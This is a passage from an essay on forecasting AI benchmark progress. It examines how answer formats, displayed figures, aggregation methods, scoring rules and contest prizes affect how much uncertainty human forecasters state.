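The temperature experiments are weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because everyone was forecasting the same place over a few days. In Washington, 7 of 24 ordinary intervals contained the result, compared with 68 of 92 intervals from bins, but one unusually warm week could have changed both figures. The questions about presidents are a better test, since each person estimated 16 different years. There, the intervals from bins contained the answer more often because they were wider (36 years compared with 18), not because people's estimates were more accurate. Their coverage was still 13 points too low.

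The number of bins also affected the answers. Haran and colleagues gave some people ten bins and others twenty over the same range of temperatures. People with twenty bins gave a probability above zero to only 1.5 times as many bins as people with ten, so their distributions covered about a quarter less of the range. Doubling the range while keeping the bins the same size made no clear difference. If this carries over to benchmarks, a form with five-point bins will produce narrower forecasts than one with ten-point bins.

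Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that bins make people less sure of themselves. Someone who sees a row of empty bins may feel obliged to put some probability in each, even those they consider impossible. This would widen the calculated interval without changing the person's beliefs.

To avoid the problem, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one of their ten preregistered studies, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then distributed probabilities across eight bins, some gave a 90% interval, and some did neither. All rated their confidence, estimated the chance that the score would be within five points of their prediction, and chose between a sure 20 cents and a bet that could pay 40 cents. Across the ten studies, filling in bins usually made people more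 confident, though sometimes it had no effect. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite, and they think that distributing the probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

These results don't directly contradict the coverage figures, because someone can become surer that the score will be within five points of their guess and still put more probability on extreme scores. The two teams disagree about whether using bins has a lasting effect. Haran and colleagues found that people who had used bins for eight presidents then gave wider ordinary intervals for the next eight (21 years, compared with 16 for people who had not yet used bins). Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this in what they consider a cleaner test.

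Someone preparing for an extreme score needs to know why bins widen the answers, though a contest organiser who wants better coverage may not. A forecaster may put a 2% chance in the top bin because they have considered a scenario that would produce such a score, or only because the bin looked empty, and a written reason would show which.

Bins also leave people to work out how much wider to make their distribution when they don't know exactly where the real one is centred, and they tend to get this wrong. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked questions such as how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work, and compared the answers with census data. People's distributions were roughly as concentrated as the real ones, but should have been wider to allow for their uncertainty about the centre. Participants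 were aware of this uncertainty but did not know how to include it.

For example, suppose commuting times had a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and someone's estimate of the average had a standard error of 10 minutes. Their distribution should have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 minutes. A person who enters 10 describes how much commuters vary but leaves out their own uncertainty about the average. Forecasters of benchmark records make the same mistake when they include the scatter around a trend but not their uncertainty about the trend.

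A follow-up question can reveal some of this overconfidence. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain. When asked later how often such intervals would contain the truth, they gave much lower figures, such as 50%. An organiser could ask anyone who enters a range of 60% to 80% how likely the record is to fall below 60% or above 80%, and let them revise the range if the answers don't match.

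### Nicholas Carlini's survey

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) found that respondents gave very narrow ranges in a survey about AI. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, he invited readers of his website to answer about 30 questions. Half asked for the probability of an event, and the other half for a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. One question asked what share of the other participants in a well-known programming contest the best available AI system would beat.

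In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) showed that respondents' ranges on this question were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain the result, whatever happened by 2027. Anyone who was unsure could have entered 0% to 100%.

This is good evidence of overconfidence even before the result is known. On a single question, an unlucky result can push coverage far below 90%, but here no result could bring it above 50%. Carlini reports that respondents were overconfident on all the other questions too. They may have disagreed partly because they had different contests in mind, but someone who doesn't know which contest will count should give a wider range.

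In AI Digest's survey, by contrast, about 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, perhaps because only the more careful respondents filled in the optional interval. The surveys also asked different people about different things, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the answer form.

### Current scores and other people's forecasts

The numbers a form displays can also influence forecasts. Hypermind showed the current records next to its questions, and one participant suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed participants. But the current record is useful information, so a forecast close to it isn't necessarily biased.

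An inaccurate starting figure can distort forecasts. When Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, they gave the current share as 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%. If the experts mainly projected growth from the 2% they were shown, the same growth in log-odds from 4.1% would have given about 31%. If they thought directly about how people will work in 2030, the correction would have made little difference. Their answers don't show which they did, so an organiser would have to show different figures to randomly chosen groups to measure the effect.

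A crowd can look more certain than it is when people see each other's forecasts before answering. If hundreds of people look at the crowd forecast first and stay close to it, their answers will agree more without containing any new information. A site can avoid this by hiding the crowd forecast until a person has entered their own. Steinhardt published his MATH forecasts from before and after he looked at Metaculus, so readers can see how much the crowd forecast changed his own.

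### Fixing the date or the score

Forecasts of the record score on a given date should be consistent with forecasts of when a given score will be reached, but people who make both don't necessarily compare them.

The expert panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon may be an example. The medians of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 and eight hours for 2030 imply a doubling time of 29 to 39 months between those dates, depending on when in 2030 the horizon reaches eight hours. For 2026, the experts' forecast implied a doubling time of seven months. Some experts may have expected such a sharp slowdown, and medians from many people need not fit together exactly. It would still help if the form showed respondents the doubling time their answers imply before they submit.

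A question about when something will happen also needs to allow the answer "never". *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the persuasion tournament put the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The remaining 25% covers later dates and the possibility that he never does.

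On a separate question, tournament participants had to give a 90% interval for the date of advanced AI. The upper end is normally the year by which the event is 95% likely to have happened. Someone who gives a 25% chance to "never" has no such year, so they must leave that possibility out or enter a year that means something else. Benchmark questions have the same problem when a score may never be reached. We can't tell from the tournament how much the form changed the answers, because its two questions described different events.

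### Combining the answers

The width of a crowd forecast also depends on how the organiser combines individual answers. Suppose one person expects a record of 60% and another expects 80%, and each enters a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Method | Middle 80% | Log score if the record is 60% or 80% | Log score if the record is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities for each score | 56–84% | −3.2 | −4.5 |
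| Average the percentiles | 64–76% | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| Take the median of the two medians | none | none | none |

Averaging the probabilities gives a curve wider than either person's, because the two disagree. It has peaks at 60% and 80% and a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or 11.2 points. If Hypermind combined its forecasts this way, the crowd's curve could have been wider than the site allowed for any one person. Averaging the percentiles gives a curve with a single peak at 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points, even though both people considered a score of 70% unlikely. The median of the medians is also 70%, but it includes no uncertainty.

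The better method depends on whether individual forecasts are already wide enough. In the earlier example of well-calibrated forecasters, the standard deviation around the crowd's centre was 1 for results and 0.5 for individual guesses, so each person's own distribution needed a standard deviation of 1.12. The table shows the results when everyone enters that width and when everyone enters half of it.

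| | Average the probabilities | Average the percentiles | Correct width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual widths are right | 1.22 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Individual widths are half what they should be | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

If individuals are calibrated, averaging their percentiles and averaging their probabilities both make the crowd forecast too wide, but averaging percentiles comes closer to the right width. If individuals are overconfident, averaging probabilities comes closer, because their disagreement widens the crowd forecast and makes up for some of the width missing from their own forecasts. The experiments on intervals suggest that overconfidence is the more common problem. Neither method can add a possibility that everyone has overlooked, as almost everyone did with MATH.

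Murphy and colleagues built pooled distributions in which, on average, 49% of the variation came from the uncertainty that individual experts stated and 51% from disagreement between experts. If these are shares of the variance, leaving out the disagreement would shrink the standard deviation to 70% of its full size.

Their charts also show the spread of the experts' medians as bands, which they warn are not confidence intervals. For FrontierMath in 2030, the median expert expected a score of 75%, and 23% of experts had a median of at least 90%. That 23% is a share of experts, not the panel's probability of a score of at least 90%. If every expert had a median of 80% and gave a 30% chance to a score of at least 90%, no expert's median would reach 90%, but the panel's average probability of such a score would be 30%.

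## How do scoring rules and prizes change the uncertainty people state?

If a form accepts any distribution, forecasters can enter exactly what they believe, but their best strategy for winning depends on how the organiser scores the answers and turns scores into money or rank. Most contests use a scoring rule that rewards honesty but give prizes only to the people with the best scores. Forecasters can then improve their chance of a prize by stating much less uncertainty than they have, and sometimes by stating more.

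### Why honesty gives the best average log score

A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than a forecaster's true beliefs. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that scores people by the probability they gave to what happened is not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. Someone who honestly answers 17% averages 0.72 under this rule, but would average 0.80 by answering 5%. With the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the 5% answer.

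The log score has this property for any set of beliefs. If a forecaster believes the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on but reports q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected loss from misreporting is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This can't be negative. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose someone believes that a benchmark record will follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points. If they report the right mean but a standard deviation of s, their expected log score is

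−ln(s√(2π)) − 10²/(2s²)

If a forecaster's uncertainty is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, reporting that width gives an expected log score of −3.7. The expected score falls to −4.0 for a report of 20, −4.5 for 5 and −7.6 for 3, so halving the width lowers the expected score more than doubling it does.

### Milder rules and wide tails

Two other proper rules are common for numerical forecasts, and for both a lower score is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole distribution with the result x:

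CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1[y ≥ x])² dy

Here F(y) is the forecast probability of a result of y or less, and 1[y ≥ x] is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. The interval score needs only a range from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α)·max(l − x, 0) + (2/α)·max(x − u, 0)

A forecaster's score is the width of the range plus a penalty for every point by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 per point.

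The table compares three forecasts centred on 60% when the record turns out to be 60% or 90%. The last forecast puts 95% of its probability in the narrow curve and spreads the other 5% evenly from 0% to 100%.

| Forecast | Log score at 60% / 90% | CRPS at 60% / 90% | 80% interval score at 60% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | −3.2 / −7.7 | 2.3 / 24.4 | 26 / 197 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | −2.0 / −52.0 | 0.7 / 28.3 | 8 / 269 |
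| The same with a 5% tail | −2.1 / −7.6 | 0.8 / 27.7 | 8 / 267 |

For a normal curve, the log penalty grows with the square of the miss, while the CRPS and interval penalties grow in proportion to the miss. The tail therefore matters far more under the log score. Including the tail raises the log penalty by 0.05 if the record is 60% and lowers it by 44 if the record is 90%. The CRPS penalty rises by 0.06 in the first case and falls by only 0.6 in the second. The interval score hardly changes, because a 5% tail barely moves the ends of an 80% interval.

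Under all three rules, forecasters still score best on average by stating their honest beliefs. But a forecaster scored by CRPS or an interval score has little reason to work out whether a jump has a 2% or a 5% chance. Unlike the log score, which depends only on the density at the exact result, the CRPS gives credit for a near miss. Metaculus considered both kinds of rule when it redesigned its scores, and chose the log score.

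### Floors under the score

Metaculus limits the log score's penalty by adding a small constant density to every forecast curve, equal to 1% of the density of a uniform forecast. On a question that runs from 0% to 100%, this adds 0.0001 per percentage point, so no result within the range can score below ln 0.0001, or about −9.2.

With this floor, the narrow curve in the table scores −9.2 instead of −52.0 at 90%, and the version with a tail scores −7.4. The tail now improves the score at 90% by 1.8 instead of 44, and still lowers it by 0.05 in an ordinary year. Adding the tail therefore raises the average score only if such surprises happen more than once in about 40 questions, compared with once in about 940 without the floor.

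A forecaster who believes in a 5% tail should still enter it, because the reward disappears only for tails thinner than the layer, which gives a record above 90% a 0.1% chance. Metaculus also scores a result beyond the end of the range as a yes/no question. If the range for a question about METR's time horizon ended at 40 hours, forecasters would get the same score for a result of 41 hours as for 400, so they would gain nothing by estimating how likely each was.

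### A contest for the best score

Suppose 100 people enter a contest with one question and one prize, which goes to the best log score. They all believe the record will be normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. If they all submit that forecast, they tie, and each can expect 1% of the prize.

One entrant decides to report a standard deviation of 3. Write z for the distance between the result and 60, divided by 10. The narrow curve is higher than the honest one when

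ln(10/3) > (z²/2)·(10²/3² − 1)

or when the result is within 4.9 points of 60. That happens 37% of the time, and the entrant then beats all 99 honest rivals at once. The expected log score has fallen from −3.7 to −7.6, but the expected share of the prize has risen from 1% to 37%.

| Reported standard deviation | Expected log score | Chance of beating 99 honest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −7.57 | 37% |
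| 5 | −4.53 | 50% |
| 9 | −3.73 | 66% |
| 10 (honest) | −3.72 | 1% share of the prize |
| 11 | −3.73 | 29% |
| 20 | −4.04 | 17% |

When forecasters compete for a prize, slightly exaggerating their confidence works best, but even a forecast that is too wide beats an honest one, because it differs from the rivals' forecasts. Too narrow is better than too wide only because results near the centre are more likely.

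The advantage shrinks once others do the same. If everyone else reports 9, an entrant does better by reporting 8, and so on. If entrants can also move the centre, they may end up submitting 100 narrow curves centred on different scores. The average of those curves could look much like the belief all the entrants share, although none of them reported it. An organiser who averages the probabilities might still get a usable crowd forecast, but measuring the coverage of individual intervals would be pointless.

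### From identical rivals to realistic ones

The worked contest overstates the gain because its honest entrants are identical, so any difference separates one person from all the rest. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed two forecasters who predict a single yes/no event and want both to score well and to beat each other. They proved that such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, and pointed out that this makes well-calibrated people look overconfident. A reader who knows how much the forecasters want to win can correct for the exaggeration, but organisers rarely know that.

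Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which they consider 20% likely. If the first forecaster reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

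*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated tournaments of numerical questions, using Metaculus' scoring rule of the time. One tournament had five questions and prizes for the top three forecasters. In it, a forecaster who knew the true distribution of every result competed against 30 others whose estimates contained errors.

| What the perfect forecaster did | Chance of a top-three place |
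|---|---|
| Reported the truth | 13.5% |
| Changed the mean and standard deviation on one question | 16.2% |
| Changed the standard deviation on two questions | 17.3% |

The gain is real but much smaller than in the worked contest. It is probably slightly overstated, because Sempere and Lawsen simulated 5,000 tournaments for each of many distortions and reported the best ones. Those distortions changed the standard deviation by 12 and 10 units, from a true value of about 20, but Sempere and Lawsen don't say whether they increased or decreased it.

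They found that distorting the forecast on a single question helped little once a tournament had about ten questions. Distorting several forecasts can still help in a longer tournament. In another simulation, with 100 entrants and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster finished in the top five about 10% of the time. Skilled forecasters who halved their standard deviation on five random questions finished in the top five about 15% of the time, even though their means were slightly wrong.

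These results all concern which forecasts would be rewarded, and they don't show how many people act on those incentives. Witkowski and colleagues describe one real case. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results said afterwards that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. His account shows that people sometimes do this, but not that it noticeably narrows a crowd's forecast.

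### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to pay everyone in proportion to a proper score. This relies on people valuing each extra dollar equally. The organiser also has to make many small payments and give up the publicity of a large prize.

Witkowski and colleagues wanted to keep the single prize. They proved that no contest whose winner depends only on the forecasts and the results can always make honesty strictly best, so they turned the prize into a lottery. With n entrants, the chance that entrant i wins is

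(1/n)·(1 + Rᵢ − average R of the others)

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1. The chances add up to 1. Entrants can't affect the other people's scores, so the only way to improve their chance is to raise their own expected score, which means being honest. The method builds on Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), who proposed in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* to pay each forecaster relative to the average of the others. It assumes only that people want to win, whatever their attitude to risk.

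With this remedy for exaggeration, skill hardly affects a forecaster's chance of winning. If 100 people compete for $5,000 and one scores 0.9 while the others average 0.8, that person's chance rises from 1% to 1.1%, worth an extra $5. Even a perfect forecaster among 99 hopeless ones would have only a 2% chance. The remedy also can't use the ordinary log score, which gives the strongest reward for a realistic tail, because that score has no lower limit.

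A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. It picks out the best forecaster almost surely if there are enough questions, but it guarantees honesty only when entrants believe that the result of one question gives no information about the others. According to Frongillo (2022), the number of questions needed for n entrants grows in proportion to n ln n, which for 100 entrants means about 460 times some constant. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes methods that need fewer questions but allow reports to be only approximately honest. Either way, there aren't hundreds of unrelated questions about benchmark records.

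Sempere and Lawsen list other options. An organiser can pay a group according to its joint score, which gives its members a reason to share what they know. The organiser can also base each person's payment partly on the accuracy of the whole crowd, but then can't fix the total budget in advance. Keeping the winners anonymous removes the temptation to gamble for fame, though the prizes might have to be larger to compensate.

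### The rules of the AI contests

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament awarded prizes by rank, which in theory can reward entrants for misstating their beliefs. Metaculus correctly told entrants that reporting their true beliefs would maximize their expected score, but only the top five won money. In the round on results 24 months ahead, first place earned $2,500 and fifth place $900.

The tournament did have some protection. Entrants had to answer all of the roughly 30 questions in each round, so they couldn't skip the hard ones. Nearly half of the $43,500 for forecasters depended on the combined results of all three rounds. But by the formula used for the earlier contests, 30 questions would be equivalent to only about eight independent ones if the correlation between each pair were just 0.1.

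We can't tell from Prieto's results whether the prizes narrowed the forecasts, because forecasts centred too high would have produced the same large misses. Comparing these forecasts with Hypermind's on the same questions wouldn't isolate the prizes' effect either, because the people and the entry form were different.

Metaculus later replaced the fixed places with a formula, which it used until March 2024. A forecaster's share of the money was proportional to the exponential of their total log score relative to the crowd's median, multiplied by the fraction of the time they had an active forecast. The exponential cancels the logarithm, which removes the incentive for forecasters to report what they believe. Suppose the crowd's median is 60% and a forecaster believes 70%. On a single question, reporting 70% multiplies their expected claim on the money by 1.04, while reporting 99% multiplies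 it by 1.16.

Since then, tournaments have used the Peer score, which is a forecaster's log score minus the average of everyone else's, times 100. Metaculus adds up each person's Peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of the total. People with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus describes this payout rule as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions.

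That condition matters, because squaring rewards variable scores as well as good ones. Suppose an honest forecaster averages 10 Peer points a question with a standard deviation of 50, and exaggerating would change this to 8 points and 60. If the totals are roughly normal, the effect on the expected squared total, counting negative totals as zero, is:

| Questions | Effect of exaggerating |
|---|---|
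| 5, independent | +17% |
| 100, independent | −21% |
| 100, with a correlation of 0.1 between scores | +10% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a small correlation can bring the problem back even in a long tournament. Metaculus reduces the problem by giving highly correlated questions less weight. But it also stopped paying prizes below $50 in tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, which makes the problem slightly worse because a modest positive score may now earn nothing.

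Steinhardt's contest on Hypermind offered $5,000 per question, spread over four years of results. Split evenly, that would have been $1,250 a year, or about $20 for each of the 60 to 70 forecasters. With so little money at stake, reputation may have mattered more. A high rank can also serve as a kind of prize, and AI Digest ranked the respondents to its 2025 survey.

Rankings can also distort best guesses. Witkowski and colleagues imagine three people who know that a result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three guess 0.5, each wins a third of the time, but if one guesses slightly less while the others stay at 0.5, that person wins almost half the time. On a survey about AI, a respondent who agrees with the crowd could raise every benchmark forecast a little. If AI then improved faster than expected, they would gain on most questions. The results from AI Digest and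 Hypermind don't show whether anyone did this.

### Late results and old forecasts

Prizes can reward accuracy only if the result is known before the money is paid. In Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), each round included questions that would resolve after the prizes were paid, usually questions about dates more than two years away, so the prizes could not depend on the accuracy of those forecasts.

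Hypermind tried to get around this in another contest, described by Sempere (2021) in *Forecasting Newsletter*. It asked the same long-range question every year and paid people for matching the forecast the crowd would make a year later. Forecasters then have to predict opinion, so they earn nothing for foreseeing a jump that the crowd still doesn't expect the next year. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, by Witkowski et al., also uses a stand-in for the result, so that forecasts can be scored immediately. On data from a large geopolitical tournament, this worked about as well as ordinary proper scores when there were few questions. The method needs a good stand-in, though, and in 2021 a crowd forecast would have been a very poor one for MATH.

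For a contest about AI in 2030, Hypermind also adjusted forecasts by asking people what they thought the crowd would say. To do this, it divided each distribution into bins and ignored any bin to which a forecaster had given less than 5%, so a 3% chance of an extreme score counted the same as no chance. Sempere objected that unlikely outcomes may be the most important ones.

Some questions can resolve early in only one direction. If the question is whether any system will score 95% within a year, "yes" can come at any time but "no" only at the end. Sempere and Lawsen showed that Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, scored such questions badly, because it averaged scores only over the days until the question resolved. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the event happens in the next two weeks and no chance after that. A "yes" then counts in full, while with a "no" those two weeks are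 only 2/52 of the total. The penalty to minimise over the probability p entered for the first two weeks is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9·(2/52)·p²

and the best answer is 74%, though the forecaster believes 10%. Metaculus avoids this by counting the remaining days as zeros, and the drawback is that people who are right early get puzzlingly small scores.

Even with a correct scoring formula, forecasters may give little weight to a "no" that is years away. A top forecaster on the forecasting site CSET-Foretell wrote under a question about antitrust lawsuits that a "yes" would earn him many points, while a "no" was probably five years away, when he would likely no longer care. When asked whether a benchmark score will be reached soon, forecasters who think like this will state a higher probability than they believe.

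Metaculus averages scores over the life of a question, so forecasters lose points by leaving an outdated forecast in place. Other contests score forecasts at a single moment. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* based its ranking and its $10,000 in prizes on the forecasts standing on 17 January. Everyone therefore competed with the same information, but the prizes gave nobody a reason to revise an AI forecast when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February.
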